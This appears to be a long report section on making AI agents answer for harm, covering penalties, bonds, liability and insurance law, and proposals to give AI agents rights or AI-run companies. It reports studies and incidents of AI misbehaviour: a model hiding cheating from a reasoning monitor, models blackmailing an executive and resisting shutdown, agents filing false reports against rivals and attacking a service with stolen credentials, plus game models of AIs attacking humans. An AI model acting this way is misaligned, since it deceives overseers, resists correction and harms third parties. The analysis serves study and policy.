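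| Deletion | The agent and whatever it had learned | The principal's, if a replacement is expensive |

Losing money, customers or access can also influence the agent itself if it knows the rule in advance and is trying to earn as much as possible.

Suspension and exclusion deter less when the principal has good alternatives. In the shared-service example, an agent earns 6 a round when both agents hold back, so it loses 18 if suspended for three rounds, more than the 15 needed to deter it when the chance of being caught is 20%. But if the principal can move the work to another service and earn 5 a round there, the loss is only 1 a round, and the suspension has to last 15 rounds.

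Governments can suspend whole models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Suspending a model stops every agent that runs on it, including those that broke no rule, so the penalty is too broad for a dispute over server time.

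Retraining changes behaviour directly, so it works even on an agent that is indifferent to penalties. Only somebody who holds the model's weights, usually the developer, can do it. Retraining can also have unintended effects. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong enough training pressure, the model learned to hide the plan and continued to cheat.

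A deleted agent makes no more decisions, but anyone who still has the weights can start another one like it. Deletion could deter other agents only if they foresaw it and wanted to avoid it, and such agents might do something worse to prevent it. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models acting as an email assistant at a fictional company often blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave them few other options, so the experiment does not show how often models would do this in practice.

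### Bonds and empty accounts

A bond is money that a principal deposits in advance and forfeits if its agent breaks a rule. A platform that holds a bond can collect the penalty without finding the principal or winning a lawsuit.

Suppose the shared service holds a bond of 10 for each agent and cannot collect more. An agent still gains 3 by overusing the service, so deterrence requires p × 10 ≥ 3, where p is the chance of being caught. That chance must be at least 30%, compared with 20% when the platform could collect 15.

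Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent that harm. It also has too little reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it would not otherwise have to pay.

The speed of AI agents makes the problem worse. If the platform reviews its logs once a day and an agent can overuse the service 20 times between reviews, the agent gains 60. A bond of 10 would not deter it even if the platform were certain to catch it. If the platform had only a 30% chance of catching it, the bond would have to be 200. A platform can keep bonds small only if it can stop an agent soon after the first violation.

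Large bonds keep out principals with little money, even if they are honest. A platform that keeps the forfeited money also has a reason to report violations that did not happen, so paying the money to the victims would be safer.

### Starting again under a new name

A principal can escape its agent's bad reputation by renaming the agent, though it cannot recover a forfeited bond that way. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) examines this problem among people who deal with each other online under names they can change at will. Suppose a bad reputation would cost an agent 15 and a new account costs 2. The principal will open a new account, so the penalty is only 2. With a 20% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 0.4, far below the gain of 3.

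Newcomers then become hard to trust, since any of them may be an old offender. Friedman and Resnick show that a community can still sustain a good deal of cooperation if newcomers accept bad treatment from established members before they receive good treatment. The shared service could require a newcomer to hold back while its established partner overuses the service. The newcomer would earn 1 a round instead of 6, so after three rounds it would have lost 15, which is as large as the penalty needs to be.

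Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation while names are free. But the dues also apply to honest newcomers, and each round of dues produces a total of 10 instead of 12. An agent started for one afternoon's work might be subject to dues the whole time it runs.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" considers two ways to make names less disposable. The first is for the community to charge an entry fee, but honest newcomers have to pay it too, and those who cannot afford it are excluded. A refundable bond is easier on honest newcomers, because agents that follow the rules get it back. The second is for a trusted intermediary to issue each person a single pseudonym for each community, using cryptography that prevents even the intermediary from linking the name to the person. With AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue one pseudonym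 per principal, not one per agent. A principal could still get another pseudonym by setting up a new company, so losing a pseudonym would be a penalty no larger than the cost of setting up the company.

### Whether to punish the software

Some legal scholars have asked whether criminal law could punish an AI system itself. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider cases where a system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no person is criminally at fault. Convicting the system might deter its developers and owners, who could lose something valuable, and would publicly condemn the wrong done to the victims.

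One objection to punishing AI agents is that software has no guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch answer that the law already convicts corporations by attributing their employees' states of mind to them, and that some offences require no guilty mind at all. The comparison with corporations is weak in the cases that interest Abbott and Sarch, because there is no guilty employee whose state of mind a court could attribute to the software. They also suggest that a court might infer intent from how a system works, for example by treating a result as intended if the system steered towards it and found ways around obstacles.

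The philosopher Robert Sparrow had objected in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. One possible reply uses H. L. A. Hart's definition of punishment, under which the consequences need only be ones people normally consider unpleasant, so a prison sentence is still a punishment if the prisoner does not mind it. But this settles only what the word means. If an agent does not mind being deleted and does not act to avoid it, the threat of deletion can deter only people.

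In *Robot Criminals* (2019), Ying Hu argues for limiting criminal liability to robots that can make moral decisions, communicate them to people and act without immediate supervision. Lima and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). Participants wanted to punish automated agents, although they did not believe that doing so would achieve deterrence or retribution. They were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, which the agents would need to pay a fine.

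Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is conceivable but not worth the disruption. They prefer to extend people's liability, for instance by creating new offences for careless design or operation and requiring each system to have a designated responsible person. This seems right wherever such a person exists, because punishing software deters mainly by hurting its owner, whom a court can penalise directly.

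The law can impose duties on software without punishing it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to place legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. Developers would design agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would help the agents' principals. Such an agent might refuse to join a cartel even if it faced no threat of a fine, but somebody would still have to make developers build it that way.

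### How liability changes care and the number of agents

Liability gives developers, deployers and users a reason to prevent agents from causing harm. A negligence rule makes a company pay for harm only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was.

Suppose each agent that a company runs has a 1% chance each year of causing someone else a $10,000 loss. A safeguard that costs $30 per agent reduces the chance to 0.2% and the expected harm from $100 to $20. The company's most useful agent earns it $95 a year before these costs, and each additional agent earns $10 less than the one before. In the table, the net benefit is the agents' total earnings minus the cost of safeguards and the expected harm.

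| Rule | Company's cost per agent | Agents deployed | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | 10 | $1,000 | −$500 |
| Negligence | $30 | 7 | $140 | $105 |
| Strict liability | $50 | 5 | $100 | $125 |

The company buys the safeguard under either liability rule. Under negligence, having the safeguard means it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it also runs a sixth and a seventh agent. These earn $45 and $35, but each costs $50 when harm to others is included. Under strict liability, the company pays for that harm and so has no reason to run either one. Shavell explained this difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

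Strict liability does not always produce the better number of agents. If each agent also gave other people $20 of benefit that the company could not charge for, seven agents would be best, and strict liability would deter the company from running two useful ones. Maarten Herbosch, whose work the Regulatory Review also summarises, regards benefits to third parties as one of the few features that make AI liability distinctive. Strict liability can also make victims careless. A clinic that expected full compensation for every server failure would have less reason to limit the requests its server accepts, unless courts reduced its award for carelessness.

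Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. An agent that makes one bad decision in a million may not count as defective. For design defects, American courts usually ask whether a safer design was feasible, which resembles a negligence inquiry. They are stricter about manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design. Herbosch would classify flawed training data as a manufacturing defect.

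### Separate companies and compulsory insurance

The figures in the table assume that the company can pay $10,000. Suppose instead that it puts each agent in a separate company with $2,000 of assets. Without the safeguard, the expected payment is 1% of $2,000, or $20 per agent. The safeguard costs $30 and would save at most $20, so the company does not buy it under either rule. It deploys eight agents, which cause $800 of expected harm and leave society as a whole $320 worse off. Courts can make owners pay the debts of a company that they deliberately left without assets, but they seldom do.

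Negligence works slightly better than strict liability for companies that can pay only part of the loss. Under negligence, an agent's company is not liable if it buys the safeguard, so buying it is worthwhile with at least $3,000 of assets. Under strict liability, the company could still be liable after buying the safeguard, so it needs at least $3,750 of assets for the purchase to be worthwhile.

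Lawmakers could require every deployer to insure each agent for the full $10,000. An insurer that could check for the safeguard would charge at least $20 with it and $100 without it. The company would then buy the safeguard and run five agents, as it would under strict liability with enough assets. But if the insurer covered the whole loss and could not check for the safeguard, the company would have no reason to buy it. The insurer would have to charge $100, and no agent earns enough to cover that.

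Insurers also depend on their customers having accidents at different times. Thousands of agents running on the same model could fail in the same week, so an insurer would need large reserves or have to limit how many such agents it covered.

An Italian decree in force since September 30, 2026 lets people harmed by an AI system sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. Courts can also presume that the system caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. These rules help victims get paid when the deployer has no money, but only if the deployer bought insurance.

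### American law and the Hawley–Murphy bill

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, but older laws cover some of the harm. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a November survey by the law firm Dickinson Wright, lists negligence, product liability and consumer protection among them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed.

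The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a hacking victim who has lost at least $5,000 sue, but only over intentional access. Intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into anything. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is suing OpenAI under California's equivalent statute, arguing that the company cannot escape responsibility by blaming an AI. OpenAI is contesting the suit.

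On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make operators liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop them.

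The bill is not law, and reports differ on whether the senators formally introduced it at the time. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they did, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes only plans to introduce it. In mid-November, the law firm Crowell & Moring listed it among proposals facing the Congress that takes office in January 2027 (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

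For developers, the bill resembles a negligence rule, since a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing for attacks that got past them. It would probably increase developers' care more than it reduced the number of agents. It also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that overuses a service it has permission to use. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed a stricter rule at a Senate hearing on September 30. As LaCasse reports, he wants developers and deployers to be strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm also considers the common law flexible enough to apply established principles of liability to AI.

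Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new ground for suing, so claimants still have to prove negligence or another basis for liability. Defendants can still deny having caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that someone else was partly to blame.

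### Europe's strict liability excludes most commercial losses

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive covers software, even when customers use it over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

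Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. Courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to do so. This helps claimants when only the developer has the agent's logs.

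However, the directive excludes most of the losses that competing agents are likely to cause. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the destruction of data they did not use for work. ActuIA notes that the directive does not cover lost money. The clinic that lost $90,000 when three companies' agents overloaded its booking server could not claim, nor could a wholesaler that lost sales because a buyer's agent reserved its stock.

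The directive takes effect through national laws, which are not all ready. The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late October that Germany had made significant progress while Spain was at an early stage. On December 4, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not published a draft. The 1985 directive still covers products already on the market. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed similar treatment for software. Its consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and the Commission does not expect to report until late that year.

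A second European directive would have helped claimants prove fault in cases outside product liability. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, but it does not give victims a general right to compensation.

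### Contracts that pass the loss to customers

While lawmakers consider making providers liable, some providers are trying to make their customers pay. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest builders of AI agents updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase similarly warned on October 13 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses.

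A contract of this kind binds only those who agreed to it. A stranger whose server the agent crashes can still sue the provider, though the provider may then try to recover any damages it pays from its customer. ActuIA notes that under the European directive, a manufacturer cannot rely on a contract term against an injured person.

Shifting the loss to the customer reduces care when the customer has little to lose or cannot judge the product. In the earlier example, a customer that expected to cover all the harm would pay up to $80 more for an agent with the $30 safeguard, so the provider would have good reason to install it. A customer with only $2,000 of assets would pay at most $16 more, which is less than the safeguard costs. A customer that could not tell whether the agent had the safeguard would pay nothing extra for it.

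Some of an agent's decisions are outside the user's control. The Regulatory Review gives the example of a developer that uses instructions hidden from the user to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. Christina Lee, one of the scholars it surveys, calls developers with such hidden influence "shadow principals" and argues that agency law does not clearly account for them. If only the user is liable for such an agent, the developer has little reason to change it.

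The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would limit these contracts. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, the bill would make terms unenforceable if they waived users' rights or unreasonably restricted the developer's liability. A deployer could also ask to be dismissed from a lawsuit if the court had jurisdiction over the developer and the developer could pay, unless the deployer was liable on separate grounds. This would tend to keep at least one solvent defendant in the case. Congress had not passed the bill, or any other federal AI law, by mid-October 2026, according to the Straits Times.

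### When nobody can be found or made to pay

All these rules assume that there is a person or company to sue, but a proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center starts from the possibility that there isn't one. Jordi Weinstock explains in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* how he, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain adapted medieval English animal law to AI. The proposal sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is accountable for them.

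| | Someone answers for it | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims | Fox: society largely tolerates it |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: the owner is liable and faces closer regulation | Wolf: regulators keep it away from anything dangerous |

To keep wolves out, high-risk agents would carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner, permissions and capabilities. This remains an academic proposal.

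The categories are harder to separate than they look. Harvard Magazine treats the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI's agents were more like escaped pit bulls, because OpenAI was identifiable and solvent. Risk also depends on the number of agents, as in the case of the clinic's server. The proposal is most useful for distinguishing owned systems (pit bulls) from ownerless ones (wolves), because liability can influence behavior only when there is an owner to hold liable.

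Product liability law offers one way to find a substitute defendant. Under the European directive, if a manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A distributor can be liable if it fails to identify its supplier, or another responsible company in the EU, within a month. Lawmakers could similarly make companies that host agents or process their payments liable when they cannot name an agent's principal. These companies would then have a reason to check identities and demand bonds before admitting an agent. They might also turn away small principals whose bonds were not worth administering. An agent running an open model on its own machine would not need a host, but it would still need access to other companies' services to trade.

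Weinstock also suggests industry-funded insurance pools and government compensation funds. These would pay victims but would do little to prevent harm unless contributions reflected risk. Suppose 100 companies share the cost of a pool equally. A company that saves $30 by leaving out the safeguard adds $80 to the pool's expected costs but pays only 80 cents of that. No one would contribute on behalf of the ownerless agents that made the pool necessary.

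Weinstock proposes corporate-style liability for agents that nobody can trace to a person. A judgment against such an agent would be worth something only if the agent had its own assets that a court could seize.

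## Giving AI agents legal standing of their own

Under current law, an AI agent owns nothing. The money it earns and the accounts it uses belong to a person or company, so a court can only take them from that owner. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the European Commission did not take up the idea. Some legal scholars now want AI systems, or companies that AI systems run, to be able to hold property, make contracts and go to court.

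The most developed case for giving AI agents legal standing rests on human safety rather than fairness to machines. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that are about as capable as people and have goals that differ from their owners'. Their argument requires only that these systems pursue their goals and anticipate what people will do, whether or not they are conscious.

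### Why both sides would attack

An owner who finds an AI pursuing goals of its own has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the owner. The AI cannot achieve its goals once it is shut down, so it has reason to resist. Its resistance gives people more reason to act against it.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between AIs and humans. Attacking means permanently stopping the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, this includes retraining the AI. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone. The table lists the AI's payoff first.

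| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI and humans each do better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, so both attack and get 1,000, although each could have had 3,000. The shared-service example has the same structure. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models of conflict are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

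Threatening to punish an AI achieves little if it already expects to be shut down, because a penalty deters by taking away something the offender would have kept by obeying.

### A right not to be shut down

Lawmakers could instead forbid people from needlessly deleting or reprogramming an AI. People could still make the AI work almost entirely for them, so in this version of the game, humans choose whether to exploit or ignore the AI, and the AI chooses whether to attack or obey.

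| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans now exploit the AI and the AI obeys, because it gets 1,500 by obeying and would get only 1,000 by attacking. In effect, the right has moved 1,500 from humans to the AI, which got 0 in the first table, and left humans with 3,500 instead of 5,000. This peace depends on the size of the payoffs. The AI will attack unless it ends up with more than 1,000. Humans must also keep more than 3,000, or they will prefer to ignore the AI, which could then gain 5,000 by attacking them. Both conditions can hold only if there is more than 4,000 to divide, so no version of the right would work if the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000.

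The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise. The right leaves humans 1,500 worse off, so they would gain by withdrawing it later. If AIs were growing stronger, humans might also want to attack before the balance of power shifted.

### Trade instead of a peace treaty

Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But they could make smaller contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3. If either side breaks the contract, a court steps in and each ends up with 2, so both do best by keeping their word.

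For its contracts to be worth anything, the AI would also need a right to own property, because otherwise anyone could take what it had earned. It would need a right to sue people who damaged it, because otherwise they could threaten it instead of paying it.

Trade benefits both sides, so humans would have a continuing reason to respect AI agents' legal rights. An attack on a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 but ends all trade, whereas 1,667 trades earn each side 5,001.

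| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If each side expects the other to attack, though, both still do best by attacking. When long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 5,001, that limit drops to about 0.1%. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, before AIs become dangerous, because humans would then be giving up something valuable, which would show that they intended to cooperate.

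### How long trade has to last

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that people and firms place on later gains. They write that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but it can also mean that no number of trades is enough to make trade worth more than an attack. A risk that trade will end has the same effect. If each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the two sides can expect 1,000 trades on average, worth 3,000 to each, so attacking is more profitable. Trade is worth more than an attack only if that chance is below 0.06%.

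The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. If the attacker also kept its earlier earnings, only future trades would give it a reason not to attack, and peace would require each side to always expect at least 1,667 more of them.

Humans also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers if computer chips were its scarcest resource, because people don't need chips to work. If its scarcest resource were energy, which people need to survive, it would gain more by taking their energy than by trading with them.

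The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from studies of people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Unlike the people in these studies, an AI might be able to copy itself or do without the other side's labour.

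### What carries over to rival agents

This model covers conflict between humans and AIs rather than competition among AIs. The argument for enforceable contracts easily extends to competing agents, because an agent that buys goods has the same temptation to keep them without paying. Peace is easier to secure between rival agents in one respect, because a court would survive an attack by one agent on another and could therefore enforce an agreement not to attack. Peace would not have to depend on thousands of future trades.

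Repeated dealings can also restrain rivals when less is at stake. In the shared-service example, suppose that once A overuses the service, B overuses it in every later round. A gains 3 immediately by overusing but then earns 3 instead of 6 in each later round. Restraint is therefore at least as profitable if A expects at least one more round on average. This requires no legal rights, but B must be able to recognise A in later rounds, so A must not be able to return under a new name.

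The argument also assumes that agents have something to gain from each other, but two copies of the same model with the same resources have little to trade. A seller may profit more from a rival's disappearance than from any deal with it. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, some agents filed false reports to remove competitors.

Rights change an agent's incentives only if the agent keeps what it earns and has lasting goals to spend it on. An agent that trades for a retailer earns money for the retailer, which can already own property and sue. Salib and Goldstein also treat all AIs as a single player, although competition involves at least two, and they leave open how to tell one AI from another.

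Finally, peace benefits people in their model because humans are one of the two players. When both players are AI sellers, peace between them may raise prices for human customers.

### The algorithmic corporation

To address the counting problem, Yonathan Arbel, Salib and Goldstein propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners would have to disclose their names, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

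An AI manager would hold the A-corp's secret digital key and could issue tokens that give other AIs limited permissions. One agent's token might let it read network settings but not change them, while another's might allow purchases of up to $100. Banks and trading partners would check a token before accepting an instruction. Any act with valid credentials would count as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp could not claim that an agent had exceeded its authority.

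A victim would sue the A-corp and collect from its assets. The owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, though courts could make them pay more if they had left the A-corp with too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongdoing would also be liable. Arbel and colleagues prefer limited liability because owners often could not have prevented the harm, and because it would encourage people to register their agents. They would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed.

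### Letting AIs sort themselves

A penalty has to fall on the right group of AIs to deter them. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame, and only punishing both will deter them. A court dealing with AIs would need to know which of them share goals.

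It is hard to observe whether an AI model treats the survival of a copy as its own, and the answer may vary between models. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down. Those models resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy, which suggests that at least some of them treat a copy's survival as partly their own.

The A-corp is meant to get AIs to sort themselves into groups with shared goals. Whatever an AI's goal, it needs money and computing power, so a manager has reason to give broad permissions only to AIs that share its goals. Suppose one copy of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the first manages the A-corp, it might let the second research car services to the airport but not buy plane tickets. Some managers will misjudge which AIs to trust, but Arbel and colleagues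 expect A-corps whose agents work against each other to run out of money and close, leaving those whose agents share goals.

This prediction comes from economic theory and concerns how well an A-corp's agents work together, not whether they obey the law. Competition eliminates companies that waste money, but an A-corp whose agents all cooperated in defrauding customers could do well if it was seldom caught. A coherent company may also break a rule when it knows the penalty, as firms did in most runs of the *Institutional AI* experiment.

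The A-corp also fits awkwardly with Salib and Goldstein's argument, in which the AI keeps what it earns. If an A-corp's owners could withdraw its money at any time, the AI would again have little to lose, but few people might want to invest in one without that right.

A registry like the one Blycha and colleagues propose could identify who is responsible for an agent without creating a new legal person. An A-corp adds a separate pool of assets, but usually also limits what a victim can collect.

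### Companies without people

Software may already be able to control a company in parts of the United States. Shawn Bayern described a method in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). Someone sets up a limited liability company (LLC) under an agreement that requires it to follow a particular program's output. The founder then leaves, and the company continues with no members. Many statutes dissolve an LLC that stays without members for too long, and lawyers disagree about whether the founding agreement can override this. Alternatively, two such companies could own each other.

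In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted that software could control companies, but thought this made AI more dangerous. He expected such companies to do best in crime, where software has an advantage because it cannot go to prison. A company would also let the software trade under a name without revealing that no person was in charge. LoPucki doubted that any single government could stop this. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and they compete for registrations, so a company banned in one place could move to another.

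Disclosing owners would answer part of LoPucki's objection, but only for software registered as an A-corp. Anyone who wanted to stay anonymous could use an ordinary LLC instead. Arbel and colleagues note that many states do not require LLCs to disclose their owners, and that the US Treasury exempts companies created in the United States from reporting theirs. They doubt enough people would adopt the A-corp voluntarily, and in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) they call for mandatory registration in high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare.

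### Argentina's bill

On May 29, 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill that would allow companies run by AI. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* (2026) explains that a company could do business through AI agents without employees, as long as its name included the word "Automated". The bill would also create a separate type of company that operates through smart contracts and a blockchain. Milei promoted the plan in the Financial Times on June 4. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, these companies could have human shareholders but would not need any.

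The bill would make an automated company's assets available to compensate people its agents harm. It would also keep some people responsible, according to legal analyses of the draft reported in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). Even the most autonomous type of company would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Directors who configured or supervised an AI system would remain responsible for what it did. But if the promoter's liability covers only those early obligations, the victim of a later accident would have to seek compensation from the company's assets or from a director.

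The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that removing a clearly accountable person creates the kind of gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that an AI agent deserves no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei replied that a named company would be easier to regulate than software that nobody owned. *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), from Milei's Oficina del Presidente, pointed out that Harari himself had praised limited liability in his book *Sapiens*.

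Arbel and colleagues support the idea of such companies but think the bill omits what would make them accountable. The bill doesn't provide for digital keys, disclosure of owners or a registry of agents, so a victim might not be able to find out which company's agent caused the harm. Regulators might have trouble filling the gap because, as Marval notes, the bill would forbid public registries from restricting the law or attaching conditions to it.

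An opinion piece in the Buenos Aires Times, *Artificial Intelligence and natural stupidity* (2026), asked whether companies like these would want votes in return for paying taxes. Salib and Goldstein argue that private rights do not require political rights. American courts, for example, enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote in federal elections.

The minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, presented the bill to a Senate committee on June 24, according to Convergencialatina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026). Congress had not yet decided on it as of July 3. The government hopes the law will attract AI businesses to Argentina. LoPucki worried about this kind of competition between governments.

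### American states that rule out personhood

Several American states have instead passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise such personhood, and also covers land, bodies of water, plants and animals.

These laws do not clearly rule out an A-corp, because the company would be the legal person, not the AI that ran it. Company law may be the greater obstacle. Delaware, for example, requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed a broader ban on AI systems owning property or managing companies.

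### Shells that protect their owners

An A-corp with few assets would be judgment-proof, which might attract owners who wanted to avoid paying for the harm their agents cause.

Arbel and colleagues could reply that people can already limit their losses by putting an agent in an ordinary LLC, and that an A-corp would at least identify its owners. Knowing who the owner is helps a victim who can prove that the owner was at fault, but other victims could still go unpaid if the A-corp has no money. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to require A-corps to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital.

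### Agents that become rich or powerful

An AI with property rights could use its earnings to become too strong to control. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI could not buy weapons or invest in political influence, and it could improve its own abilities only with human oversight. Regulators could require it to record how it used its computing power. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, penalties would depend on how far it helped the AI escape control. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AIs a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely.

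They argue that rights cannot make conflict more likely, because in their model humans and moderately powerful AIs would otherwise attack each other. The rights could still make a conflict worse by delaying it until the AI was stronger. The argument also depends on the first table being right. If people could have kept control of an AI without granting it rights, its wealth would be an additional risk.

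Another difficulty is that rights can be taken away. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would override AI rights if some AIs did something catastrophic, and they regard this as a safeguard. But an AI that had kept all its contracts might then lose its property because of what other AIs did. The more likely it thought this was, the less it could count on future trade, and the less reason it would have not to attack.

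Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade. They expect most AIs to fall well short of this. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. An AI that was certain to capture everything intact would have no reason to accept an equal split.

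An agent can escape a court's control with much less power than that. Fining an A-corp or seizing its assets has no effect on an agent that gets its computing power elsewhere. It might use other people's accounts, much as OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials to attack Hugging Face.

### Enforcement without personhood

Many sanctions, such as confiscating a bond or closing an account, work without making an AI a legal person. Courts can also act against property directly. In maritime law, for example, a claimant can sue a ship itself and have it sold to pay the debt. Lawmakers could similarly let victims claim against an agent's account without giving the agent any right to make contracts or sue.

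Personhood also does not guarantee that a penalty will work, because it does not help anyone notice a violation or make the agents running an A-corp respond to a fine.

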